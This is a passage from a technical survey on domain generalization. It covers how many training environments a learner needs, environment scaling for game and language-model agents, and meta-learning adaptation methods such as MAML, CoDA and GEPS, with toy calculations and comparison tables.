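| 10 × 100 | 0.10025 | 0.47 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.01025 | 0.15 |
| 500 × 2 | 0.00225 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.00125 | No estimate possible |

With ten environments, the estimate of the mean slope would still have a variance of 0.1 even with unlimited examples. Examples from the same environment have a correlation of 0.8, so the 1,000 examples from ten environments give an estimate only about as precise as 12 or 13 examples would if each came from a different environment.

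A pooled predictor does best with 1,000 environments and one example from each, but the data then don't show how much of the variation comes from the slopes and how much from noise. The product xy has a variance of 1.25 across environments. If the slopes and noise are normal, the data would have the same distribution if every environment had a slope of 2 and the noise had a variance of 1.25.

The difference matters once the learner has a labelled example from a new environment. If the slopes really vary, the learner should move its slope 80% of the way from 2 towards the value estimated from that example, which reduces the expected error from 1.25 to 0.45. If all the variation is noise, the learner should ignore the example, and moving 80% of the way would increase the expected error from 1.25 to 2.05.

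Two examples from each environment are enough to tell these cases apart, because the two examples share the slope but not the noise. The 500 × 2 design estimates the mean slope almost as well as 1,000 × 1, and its estimate of how much the slopes vary is the best in the table. When the hidden parameter is many numbers instead of one slope, each environment needs more examples.

### Low error in nearly every new environment

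Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study a stricter goal than low average error. They want a predictor h whose error rate is at most τ in nearly every environment:

P( error of h in a new environment ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − γ,

where the probability is over the random draw of the environment. A predictor with an average error of 25% could fail this test badly, for example by being perfect in three-quarters of environments and wrong about everything in the rest.

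Dwork and colleagues' main assumption is that some predictor in the class has an error at least α below τ in every environment. They assume nothing else about how the environments are related. Their learner chooses the predictor whose largest error across the training environments is smallest, which is group DRO applied to error rates. It needs enough examples from each environment to estimate the error of every predictor in the class, and the number required grows with the VC dimension.

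Since one predictor is good everywhere, the predictor the learner chooses will be good in all the training environments. It may still be bad elsewhere if it did well in training by luck. This risk is easy to bound for a finite class of predictors. A predictor that fails in a share γ of all environments has probability (1 − γ)^k of failing in none of k randomly drawn ones. With four predictors and 100 training environments, the chance that at least one predictor with a failure rate above 4.4% does well in all 100 is less than 5%.

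For infinite classes, Dwork and colleagues replace the number of predictors with the domain shattering dimension. A set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some predictor in the class has an error below τ − α in every environment in one group and above τ in every environment in the other. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. In a shattered set, low error in some environments gives no information about the error in the others.

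For example, let τ be 0.3 and α be 0.05, so errors below 25% are low and errors above 30% are high. The class consists of four rules, which classify a patient as ill if a test score is at least 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. In hospital A, 40% of patients are ill with a score of 2, and the rest are healthy with a score of 0. In hospital B, 20% are ill with a score of 1, 20% are healthy with a score of 3, and the rest are healthy with a score of 0.

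| Rule: ill if the score is at least | Error in hospital A | Error in hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |

All four combinations of low and high error occur, so the rules shatter the two hospitals. Shattering three hospitals would take eight rules, so the dimension is 2. The VC dimension of the same rules is 1, because no rule classifies one patient as ill and a higher-scoring patient as healthy.

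If the domain shattering dimension is d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's predictor fails in a share of new environments that is at most of order

(d log² k + log(1/δ))/k.

Halving the failure rate therefore takes slightly more than twice as many environments. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, though for a slightly stricter threshold and a slightly larger family of environments.

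The dimension is at most of order V log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, and some families of environments reach this limit. Any class that is learnable from i.i.d. data in the standard theory can therefore also meet this goal with a finite number of environments. Reducing the margin α from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the limit. The dimension can be much lower than the limit, and is at most 1 if the environments are so similar that any predictor with a low error in one has nearly the same error in the others.

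These results describe how the required number of environments grows, but they don't give a number for a real dataset. The bounds leave out constants, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the dimension is generally hard to compute.

### When no predictor is good everywhere

Posterior drift can break the assumption that one predictor is good everywhere. In the earlier annotator example, the answer "positive" is wrong 80% of the time for strict annotators, and "negative" is wrong 90% of the time for lenient ones. The guarantee then applies only for τ above 0.8, where it is useless, and recruiting more annotators doesn't change this. Milder drift does less harm. If strict annotators instead said "positive" with probability 0.7, that answer would be wrong at most 30% of the time for either group.

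Even when the assumption holds, the goal may not suit every application. Dwork and colleagues compare a predictor that is wrong 30% of the time in every environment with one that is perfect in half the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the other half. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is only 25%. They count this as a failure of pooled training, but someone who cares about average error would also choose the second predictor.

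Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, keep average error as the goal and allow posterior drift. In their hard cases, each environment has its own labels for the same m inputs, and the learner has to find the most common label for each input. Every environment in effect casts one vote per input, however many examples it supplies. With k environments and unlimited examples from each, the worst-case excess error of any algorithm is at least of the order of the smaller of

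(m − 1)/(kh) and √((m − 1)/k),

where h is a lower limit on how one-sided the votes are, from 0 (possibly an even split) to 1 (unanimous). When the votes may be nearly even, halving the excess error takes four times as many environments. This excess is measured against the best single predictor, so it comes on top of whatever that predictor loses by compromising.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results on DomainBed to its small number of environments. A worst-case bound can't establish this, because real datasets may be much easier than the worst case. Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment on Colored MNIST, drawing each training environment's colour–label relation at random and testing on images whose colour carried no information about the label.

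| Training environments | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 12 | 72.8% | 69.7% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

Accuracy approaches the 75% that shape alone allows. However, each environment added 7,000 images, so the total amount of data grew with the number of environments. The design also favours pooling. The random colour relations average out to no relation, as in the test environment, so a pooled model with enough environments has nothing to gain from colour. This may be why IRM never matched the pooled model, although Wang and colleagues also used default settings for every method.

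### Number and diversity

A few well-chosen environments can be more useful than many random ones. In the toy problem, two environments with slopes of 1 and 3 would give an estimate of the mean slope with a variance of only 0.25/(2n), because their slopes average exactly 2. But choosing them requires knowing the distribution of slopes in advance. The number of environments still matters for IRM, which needs more environments than there are unstable dimensions.

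Zheng and Teng argue that the shift between training environments matters more than the number of environments. They trained on two Colored MNIST environments at a time and tested on a third, in which colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. Pooled training scored 28.3% when the disagreement rates in training were 10% and 20%, and 49.5% when they were 10% and 50%. IRM improved more, from 15.2% to 57.4%.

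For pooled training, this comparison has the same weakness as their regression example, because two identical environments with a 30% disagreement rate would give the same pooled data without any shift. Pooled training improved because colour became a worse guide than shape. Colour was right 70% of the time on average, down from 85%, while shape was right 75% of the time. IRM, unlike pooled training, uses the environment labels, so diversity could explain part of its gain. Training IRM on two environments that both have a 30% rate would show how much.

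Zheng and Teng's theorems give little further support. Their bound applies to any estimate, including one that ignores the data, and the quantity they interpret as the amount of shift is only an upper limit on the shift.

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a required number of examples per environment that falls as environments are added but never drops below a fixed minimum. The proof assumes that the pooled predictor's average training loss is no higher than the average loss of predictors fitted to each environment separately. The reverse is true when the environments have different best predictors. In the annotator example, the pooled predictor is wrong 45% of the time and the separate ones 15%. The requirement also comes from an upper bound on error, which can show how many examples are sufficient but not how many are necessary. In the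 toy problem, one example per environment was enough to estimate the mean slope.

Zheng's companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), has a similar weakness. Its main probability bound multiplies the allowed deviation by the number of examples without rescaling the other side to match, which makes the guarantee far too strong. Neither paper is a sound basis for planning a dataset.

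### Game levels

Video games make it easy to vary the number of environments, because a program can generate each level from a random seed. Early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its own actions. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game, and found that agents trained on 16,000 levels still did worse on new levels than on the training levels. In some of the 16 games in their later Procgen benchmark, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close this gap. With only a few hundred levels, an agent could often do well in training by memorising them.

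Extrapolating from curves like these is risky. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examines the effect of training compute, not the number of levels, in Starpilot (one of the Procgen games) and Craftax, which also has generated levels. Trends in the average score did not extrapolate to larger training runs, but trends in a rating adapted from chess did. In Craftax, even the best result for a given amount of compute did not follow a single simple law throughout training. The paper argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary reinforcement learning environments.

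### Environments for language-model agents

For an agent built on a language model, an environment is usually a piece of software, such as a website, a code repository or a simulated app, together with a program that checks whether the agent completed its task. Developers now generate thousands of these environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that people use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under fixed rules, or building new worlds with different rules.

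Most results show gains from training on more environments. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments that generate reasoning problems, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and held out 50 of them for testing. Training on larger subsets of the others consistently improved accuracy on the held-out ones. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, and the gains slowed after 500.

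*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, based on training with 50, 75 and 85 environments. But the second increase is only ten environments, compared with 25 for the first, so a smaller gain would be expected even without diminishing returns.

Adding environments usually adds tasks and training data too, so these results don't show which of them helps. Some comparisons control for the amount of data, with mixed results. In *Forge* (2026), a model trained on ten types of optimisation problem scored 53.6 on unfamiliar benchmarks, and one trained on three types, with 3.3 times as much data per type, scored 53.0. Spreading the data across more types did no harm, but a gap of 0.6 points is weak evidence that it helped. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments led to better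 results on unfamiliar mathematics tests than training on 25,000 real programming problems. The two sets also require different kinds of reasoning, which might explain the result equally well.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran the most careful comparison. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task separately. When they varied environments or tasks, they kept the number of task–environment pairs and training updates constant. They then fitted a curve of the form

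L = L∞ + K · D^(−a),

where L is minus the logarithm of the success rate, L∞ is the level that more data cannot improve, and D is the quantity they varied. A larger exponent a means a faster improvement. For a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, the exponent was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of task that they tried.

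The number of environments depends heavily on what counts as a new one. He et al. distinguish a new world, such as another code repository or app, from a structural change to an existing one, such as different tools or a different checking program. If a new random seed changes neither the world nor its structure, they count the result only as new content.

| Quantity doubled | Exponent | Reduction in L − L∞ |
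|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structural variants of a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Random seeds | 0.07 | 5% |

In one test with the number of coding environments fixed at 64, replacing 64 variants of one repository with eight variants each of eight repositories raised success on unseen repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%. The same study found that adding tasks brought almost no benefit when there were few environments.

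The low exponent for random seeds seems to conflict with the game results, since levels of the same game differ mainly in their seeds. A likely reason is that the game agents started from scratch and could memorise levels, whereas a pretrained language model already has general skills to build on. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) reports that one environment was enough for agents learning to search for information. Agents trained in a single fictional universe did about as well in newly generated universes, including one ten times as large. The same search method applied in these universes, although all the facts were new.

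Environments cost more than tasks, so a higher exponent alone doesn't make them the best purchase. He et al. put the cost of a synthetic environment at $4.10 and that of a synthetic task at $0.18. Tasks usually give more improvement per dollar than structural variants, because the two have similar exponents and tasks cost less. New worlds are the best purchase up to roughly $40 each, but a repository with working tests may well cost more than that.

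Some developers already train on few tasks per environment. One training run in *AgentMercury* (2026) used 3,200 tasks from 2,313 environments, or about 1.4 per environment. This resembles the 1,000 × 1 design, although the agent can attempt each task many times. *AgentMercury* cites the wide coverage as a strength, but coverage alone doesn't show that training on fewer environments with more tasks each would have worked less well.

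More environments can also make an agent worse. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text agents on increasing numbers of environments from a pool of 200, keeping total compute fixed. Performance did not improve steadily, and it sometimes fell when they added environments.

The toy calculation leaves out one possible cause, that training on one environment can undo what the model learned from another. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that a single model trained on a set of environments had a lower average score than separate models trained on each one (43.2 against 48.4). When they replaced the images with text descriptions and left the tasks unchanged, the gap nearly disappeared (69.5 against 70.4). The conflict therefore seems to arise when the model has to learn to read the state of each environment from images as well as learn the rules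 of the tasks.

Their remedy was to select environments instead of adding more. They broke down agents' behaviour into 72 basic abilities, then chose 30 of 200 environments that together covered all 72 with little overlap or conflict. Training on the 30 could outperform training on all 200. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) suggests different criteria. It found that agents kept more of their general ability after training in environments with richer information and harder planning, but it compared only a few environments and describes its evidence as indicative.

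## Adapting to a new environment by fitting a few parameters

In the toy problem, a pooled model's error cannot fall below 1.25, however many environments it trains on, because it uses the same slope in every environment. A model can do better if it is first given a few labelled examples from the new environment, called the adaptation set. The usual approach is to learn what the training environments have in common, then fit only a small part of the model in each new environment.

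### Shrinking towards the average slope

Suppose training has shown that the slopes in the toy problem have mean 2 and variance 1, and that the noise has variance 0.25. A new environment then supplies n labelled pairs. Multiplying each label by its input gives n noisy readings of the new slope, and z̄ is their average. A sensible fit balances these readings against what training has shown about slopes in general:

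minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)² + 0.25 · (w − 2)² over w.

This is least squares with a penalty for moving away from the average slope. The solution is

w = 2 + s · (z̄ − 2), with s = n/(n + 0.25).

With one example, this gives the 80% move described earlier, and with five the learner moves 95% of the way. The excess error (the part above the unavoidable 0.25) comes partly from not moving far enough and partly from following the noise:

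(1 − s)² · 1 + s² · 0.25/n = 0.25/(n + 0.25).

| Examples from the new environment | Excess error with the penalty | Excess error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No estimate possible |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

The penalty weight of 0.25 is the noise variance divided by the slope variance. No other weight gives a lower expected error.

The penalty makes little difference here because there is only one number to fit and the examples are not very noisy. If the noise had a variance of 4, fitting a single example without a penalty would give an excess error of 4, four times as bad as not adapting. The right penalty would then be 4, and it would reduce the excess error to 0.8. Adapting a neural network with thousands of weights to one short recording from a new environment is closer to this noisy case. This requires a good starting point, a limit on how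 far the weights can move from it, and preferably a small set of directions in which they can move.

### Training a starting point: MAML

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) looks for a good starting point. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed it for any model that learns by gradient descent. Training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model starts from shared weights w and takes a gradient step on a few examples from environment e:

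wₑ = w − α∇L̂ₑ(w).

Here L̂ₑ is the average loss on those examples and α is the step size. For each environment in a batch, the outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights wₑ on other examples from that environment. It then updates w to reduce the total of these losses. In a new environment, the model starts from the final w and takes the same kind of step.

The difference from pooled training is in where each method measures the loss:

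pooled training: minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w)

MAML: minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w − α∇L̂ₑ(w)).

Pooled training optimises weights to do well on average without adaptation, while MAML may produce weights that do badly in every environment until one gradient step improves them a lot.

Changing w also changes the inner step, so the exact outer gradient involves second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation. Finn and colleagues found that leaving them out barely reduced accuracy. When the model had to tell five new kinds of object apart after seeing one picture of each, its accuracy was 48.1% without second derivatives and 48.7% with them.

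Finn and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses sine waves. Each environment is a wave with its own amplitude, between 0.1 and 5, and its own phase, between 0 and π. A network trained on the pooled data can at best learn the average of these waves. If amplitude and phase are uniformly distributed, that average is a single wave with an amplitude of about 1.6, which is wrong for nearly every environment. When fine-tuned on five points from a new wave, the pooled network overfitted badly, while the MAML network recovered the wave. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, the MAML network predicted the other half roughly correctly, so it had evidently learned that the curves repeat.

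### When MAML's starting point beats the pooled one

In the toy problem, MAML has no advantage over pooled training. With one example, a gradient step of size 0.4 from slope 2 moves 80% of the way to the observed value, exactly as the penalised fit does, so the step size controls how far the slope moves, just as the penalty does. The best starting slope is still the mean, which pooled training finds without an inner loop.

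Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2022), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, worked out when MAML and pooled training give different starting points in linear regression. The answer depends on how hard the environments are, meaning how slowly gradient descent converges in each. Where the inputs vary little, the loss is nearly flat and one gradient step makes little progress. If all environments are equally hard, the two starting points are the same.

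A variant of the toy problem shows what happens otherwise. Half the environments are easy, with inputs of ±1 and slopes centred on 2. The other half are hard, with inputs of ±0.5 and slopes centred on 4 with variance 1. Pooled least squares gives a slope of 2.4, close to the easy environments, because large inputs count for more in the squared error. With plenty of adaptation data, one gradient step of size 0.5 reaches the right slope from any starting point in an easy environment, but closes only a quarter of the gap in a hard one. MAML therefore starts at 4, the mean slope of the hard environments, since the gradient step corrects any starting error in the easy ones. After the step, its excess error in the hard environments is 0.14, compared with 0.50 from the pooled starting point.

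For the general case, Collins and colleagues derive an approximate ratio of the two excess errors:

pooled / MAML ≈ 1 + R²/r.

R is the distance between the centres of the hard and easy environments' solutions, and r is the variance of the hard environments' solutions around their centre (both measured per dimension). MAML is worthwhile when the hard environments' solutions are close to one another and far from the easy ones'. If the hard environments' solutions are widely scattered, no starting point is close to most of them. The hard environments also must not be too hard, because inputs that hardly vary produce very little error whatever the slope.

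The formula assumes many more adaptation examples than dimensions, which is odd for a method designed for a handful of examples. Collins and colleagues point out, however, that the effective number of dimensions may be much smaller than the nominal one. The advantage also depends on limiting adaptation to one gradient step. In the example above, a learner using least squares would find the slope exactly in both kinds of environment, regardless of its starting point.

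Neural network experiments by Collins and colleagues partly support the theory. The models had to tell five handwritten characters apart after one example of each. The characters came from five alphabets in the easy problems and from a single alphabet in the hard ones. The experiments also reduced the number of alphabets used across the hard problems from ten to two, which should make those problems more alike. MAML's accuracy on new hard problems rose from 81.2% to 95.4% with this change, while the best pooled model stayed at about 48%.

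But MAML also led by about 30 points on the easy problems, so hardness can't fully explain its advantage. In tests like these, the five characters are usually renumbered for each problem, so the same character can be class 1 in one problem and class 4 in the next. This is an extreme form of posterior drift. If the experiment followed that practice, a model without an inner loop had almost nothing consistent to learn during training. The linear theory also leaves out the possibility that MAML learns better features, as it seems to have done with the sine waves.

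### CoDA: shared weights and a context vector

MAML adapts every weight in the network, which risks overfitting when there is very little data. Context-informed dynamics adaptation (CoDA), which Kirchmeyer and colleagues tested on the predator–prey systems, adapts the weights only along a few directions learned from the training environments.

The weights for environment e are

wₑ = w₀ + Vcₑ.

All environments share the base weights w₀ and the matrix V, but each has its own very short context vector cₑ. For the predator–prey systems, the network has about 8,600 weights and the context vector has two entries. Each column of V is a direction in weight space, and each entry of cₑ sets how far the weights move along the corresponding direction.

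Training fits all three parts together, using the environment labels to decide which trajectories share a context:

minimise Σₑ [ Lₑ(w₀ + Vcₑ) + λ‖Vcₑ‖² ] over w₀, V and all the cₑ.

The penalty keeps every environment's weights close to the shared weights w₀ and limits overfitting. It also favours a w₀ that needs only a small change to fit any training environment. In practice, Kirchmeyer and colleagues penalise V and cₑ separately. One version of the penalty on V pushes whole rows to zero, so many of the network's weights are the same in every environment.

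For a new environment, they freeze w₀ and V and fit only the context, starting from zero. If the loss near w₀ is approximately quadratic, the best context has a closed form:

cₑ = −(VᵀHₑV + 2λVᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀgₑ,

where gₑ is the gradient of the new environment's loss at w₀ and Hₑ is its matrix of second derivatives. With two context entries, the matrix to invert is only 2 × 2. The toy problem is a special case, with w₀ = 2, V = 1 and λ = 0.25. Its gradient is −2n(z̄ − 2) and its second derivative is 2n, so the formula gives c = n(z̄ − 2)/(n + 0.25), the same adjustment as before. For the toy problem the result is exact. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so Kirchmeyer and colleagues fit the context by gradient descent.

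### How long the context should be

Two of the predator–prey rates, β and δ, vary between ecosystems, and CoDA's context has two entries. Kirchmeyer and colleagues recommend giving the context as many entries as there are varying parameters, and support this with an argument about gradients. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, each rate multiplies a fixed term, so changing β and δ can change the law of motion in only two independent ways. With squared error, the gradient at w₀ depends linearly on the true law of motion. The gradient over all 8,600 weights therefore also varies between ecosystems in at most two independent ways, so two directions are enough for a first step towards any ecosystem.

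The experiments support this argument. The error was lowest with a context of two entries when two rates varied, and with four entries when four rates varied. Shorter contexts did worse because they could not represent every difference between ecosystems, and longer ones did slightly worse because they made the fit more flexible than necessary. The fitted contexts were also close to a linear function of the true β and δ.

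The rule seems less firm on two other systems, for which *GEPS* (Kassaï Koupaï, Mifsut Benet and colleagues, 2024) tried contexts of 1 to 16 entries. On the Gray–Scott equations, which describe two reacting chemicals, two rates vary, and CoDA did best with two entries. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the environments varied in three ways, and CoDA did best with eight entries, although its error was only slightly lower than with two (0.0178 compared with 0.0203). The gradient argument applies to small moves from w₀. Over longer distances, the best weights may follow a curve as a rate changes, and a curve can span more directions than there are rates.

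Blanke and Lelarge (2023), in *Interpretable Meta-Learning of Physical Systems*, advise using more context entries than there are varying parameters, but fewer than there are training environments. With as many entries as environments, a model could reserve one entry for each environment and share nothing. Their own method, CAMEL, makes the prediction itself linear in the context:

f(x) = b(x) + cₑ · v(x),

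where b and the list of features v(x) come from neural networks that all environments share. Fitting a new environment is then ordinary least squares on the learned features, with no gradient descent. The toy problem has this form too, with b(x) = 0 and v(x) = x. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, though, so the adaptation set needs at least as many examples as the context has entries.

### Which part of the model to adapt

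LEADS and CAVIA, two methods often compared with CoDA, differ from it mainly in the part they adapt. LEADS, from a 2021 paper by Yin and colleagues, adds the outputs of two networks, one shared by all environments and one specific to each environment. It must therefore train a whole new network for each new environment, which makes it flexible but requires a lot of data. CAVIA, from a 2019 paper by Zintgraf and colleagues, fits only a context vector, as CoDA does, but uses an inner loop like MAML's during training. The context enters the network either as extra inputs or as numbers that rescale and shift the features in a hidden layer.

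Kirchmeyer and colleagues show that CAVIA's contexts are a special case of those in their own method, CoDA. Adding a context to the inputs changes the first layer's output by the same amount for every x, so it is equivalent to adjusting that layer's bias. CoDA can adjust any weight, and in their tests it had lower errors in new environments than MAML, LEADS or CAVIA.

Which layers are best to adapt depends on how the hidden parameter enters the problem. When Kirchmeyer and colleagues let the context change only the last layer, the error on the predator–prey systems was slightly lower than when it could change the whole network. On a model of yeast metabolism, where one of the varying parameters enters non-linearly, the same restriction increased the error more than tenfold. Methods like CAMEL, which in effect adapt only a last layer, may have the same problem, though CAMEL trains its features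 for that kind of adaptation.

CoDA's flexibility makes V large, since every context entry needs a column as long as the whole list of weights. GEPS, the method of Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues, reduces this cost with a low-rank update. For each layer, with weight matrix W, the weights in environment e are

Wₑ = W + A · diag(cₑ) · B.

A has one column and B has one row for each context entry, and diag(cₑ) is a diagonal matrix with the context on its diagonal, so each context entry scales the product of one column of A and one row of B. The update is still linear in the context, so GEPS can be seen as CoDA with a compressed V. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs and a context of four entries, V has 16,384 entries in CoDA, while A and B have 512 in total.

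Low-rank updates are often used to fine-tune language models, where W comes from earlier training. Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues instead train W, A, B and the contexts together from scratch, without an inner loop. In a new environment, they initialise cₑ to the average of the training contexts and fit only cₑ.

| Method | What environments share | What a new environment fits |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | Starting weights | All the weights, in a few gradient steps |
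| LEADS | One network | A second network, added to the first |
| CAVIA | All the weights | A context that acts as extra inputs or rescales features |
| CAMEL | Learned features | The coefficients of the features |
| CoDA | Base weights and directions | A context that can move any weight |
| GEPS | Base weights and low-rank directions | A context that scales the low-rank updates |

On a dataset with 1,200 training environments and a context of eight entries, GEPS had 4 million parameters, compared with 35 million for CoDA. Its error was less than a tenth of CoDA's in the training environments and about half of CoDA's in new ones.

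### GEPS against pooled training

Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues also ran an unusually direct comparison between adaptation and pooling, using Burgers' equation with a different viscosity in each environment and the Gray–Scott equations with different reaction rates. Each model had to forecast how the system would evolve from its state at one moment. GEPS used a convolutional network (CNN). The pooled models were the same CNN without a context, plus three other architectures, including the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which processes its input as a sum of waves, and a transformer called Transolver.

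In the first experiment, the number of training environments rose from 4 to 1,024, with four trajectories from each, and the models were tested on new trajectories from the same environments. The pooled models' errors barely changed, while GEPS improved. In the second, the number of environments stayed at four and the number of trajectories from each rose from 4 to 1,024. The pooled models again soon stopped improving, while GEPS continued to improve.

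The toy problem predicts this plateau. A single snapshot of a fluid contains little information about its viscosity, so a pooled model can only forecast something like an average of the possible futures. Training a separate CNN for each environment worked much better than pooling, which confirms that the network could learn each system. GEPS matched or beat these separate models with a single set of shared weights.

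In this test, however, GEPS had an advantage unrelated to how it was trained. It used the context it had already learned for each environment, which in effect identified the environment, and the pooled models had no such information. The test in new environments is fairer because each method received one trajectory, which GEPS used to fit a context and the pooled networks used for fine-tuning. GEPS still had much lower errors, whether training had covered 4 environments or 1,024. It also beat Poseidon, a large model pretrained on many equations, though Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues could test Poseidon only on Gray–Scott.

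The comparison is harder for GEPS when every model sees several past states instead of one, because a sequence of states shows how fast the system is changing and so gives a pooled model some information about the hidden parameter. The table gives the relative error after training on four environments.

| Model | Training environments: 3 states | 5 states | 10 states | New environments: 3 states | 5 states | 10 states |
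|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Burgers** | | | | | | |
| Transolver | 0.195 | 0.112 | 0.056 | 0.322 | 0.303 | 0.249 |
| FNO | 0.428 | 0.307 | 0.061 | 0.768 | 0.643 | 0.255 |
| CNN | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.032 | 0.444 | 0.334 | 0.063 |
| GEPS | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.001 (?) | 0.009 |
| **Gray–Scott** | | | | | | |
| Transolver | 0.182 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.433 | 0.390 | 0.360 |
| FNO | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.193 | 0.467 | 0.387 | 0.403 |
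| CNN | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.351 | 0.218 | 0.223 |
| GEPS | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.051 |

The entry with a question mark is probably a misprint. The paper gives 0.00104, about an eighth of GEPS's error in its training environments and far below its errors with three or ten states. A value of 0.0104 would fit the rest of the row.

For Transolver, a longer history closes much more of the gap to GEPS in training environments than in new ones. On Burgers' equation, going from three states to ten reduces the gap by 72% in training environments and by 21% in new ones. The FNO shows a weaker version of the same pattern on Burgers. A natural explanation is that four environments are enough for a network to learn to recognise those four from their histories, but not enough to learn how viscosity affects the motion in general. The CNN's results don't fit this explanation, since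 its gap on Burgers shrinks by about 85% in both training and new environments, and its gap on Gray–Scott shrinks more in new ones. Still, with ten states every pooled network is further behind GEPS in new environments than in training environments.

Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues describe the methods as close in training environments and GEPS as ten times better in new ones. Both descriptions are somewhat oversimplified. The CNN is the best comparison because GEPS uses the same network. With ten states on Burgers' equation, the CNN's error is five times that of GEPS in training environments and seven times in new ones. On Gray–Scott, the ratios are 1.7 and 4.3. The same table for 1,024 training environments would also be useful, because pooled models would have a better chance of learning to infer a hidden parameter from the history.

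### The price of fitting so little

A short context can be too restrictive. Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues tested GEPS on a turbulent fluid, where the new environments differed in viscosity, forcing and domain size. When they fitted only the context, the relative error was 0.522 with one trajectory and 0.520 with sixteen. One trajectory was evidently enough to find the best context, but that context wasn't good enough. When they also fitted the matrices A and B in the new environment, the error was 0.45 with one trajectory and 0.364 with sixteen. Fitting more parameters helped even with a single trajectory, perhaps because a trajectory of a two-dimensional fluid contains thousands of measurements.

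On such difficult systems, the choice of adaptation method can affect the error less than the difficulty of the system does. For a pendulum with new combinations of friction and driving force, GEPS had a relative error of 0.508 and LEADS 0.511, each with an uncertainty of more than 0.03.

When the equation is known, fitting its coefficients requires the fewest parameters. On Gray–Scott, where the experimenters supplied the full equation, a version of an earlier hybrid model called APHYNITY had an error of 0.002 in new environments, compared with 0.019 for GEPS without the equation. On Burgers' equation, where the supplied equation was incomplete, the same hybrid had an error of 0.307, compared with 0.053 for GEPS. Fitting a few interpretable parameters is hard to improve on when they are the only things that vary between environments, but it can be much less accurate than fitting a learned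 context when something else also varies.

### Successors since 2025

Newer methods also share some parameters across environments and fit the rest to each one, but they divide the parameters differently. Qin, Yan and Li (2025), in *Generalizing to New Dynamical Systems via Frequency Domain Adaptation*, start from an FNO and learn a filter that sets how far each frequency's weights are shared or depend on a context vector. In a new environment, their method, FNSDA, fits the context vector and a few parameters that control the shape of the network's activation functions, fewer than 100 parameters in total.

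Qin and colleagues include a pooled model with no adaptation, a comparison that many papers on adaptation leave out. The table gives root-mean-square errors (in hundredths) on new trajectories, after adaptation to one trajectory from each new environment.

| Method | Predators and prey | Yeast metabolism | Gray–Scott | Fluid flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no adaptation | 48.3 | 18.7 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
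| Pooled, then fine-tuned | 47.3 | 33.2 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| LEADS | 69.6 | 33.8 | 23.0 | 36.9 |
| CoDA (better of two versions) | 4.7 | 46.1 | 20.0 | 2.8 |
| FNSDA | 3.7 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Fine-tuning the pooled model on one trajectory made it worse on three of the four systems. Fitting one noisy example without a penalty had a similar effect in the toy calculation. FNSDA beat the unadapted model on all four systems, CoDA on two, and LEADS on none.

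CoDA's poor results on yeast metabolism and Gray–Scott are surprising, since it did well on both systems in the tests by Kirchmeyer and colleagues. The difference may come from how Qin and colleagues ran it. They list CoDA as updating at least 35,000 parameters in each new environment, whereas the original method updates only the context, which had at most two entries. Updating the shared weights as well would have exposed CoDA to the same overfitting as ordinary fine-tuning, but the count may include parameters that stayed frozen, in which case the poor results need another explanation. Either way, the table is better evidence for including an unadapted baseline than for ranking FNSDA above CoDA.

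Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PDE-JEPA*, use a structure close to CAMEL's. Their model first learns a compressed description q of the system's state, and then a law of motion for it:

dq/dt = C(q) + Σⱼ rⱼ Dⱼ(q).

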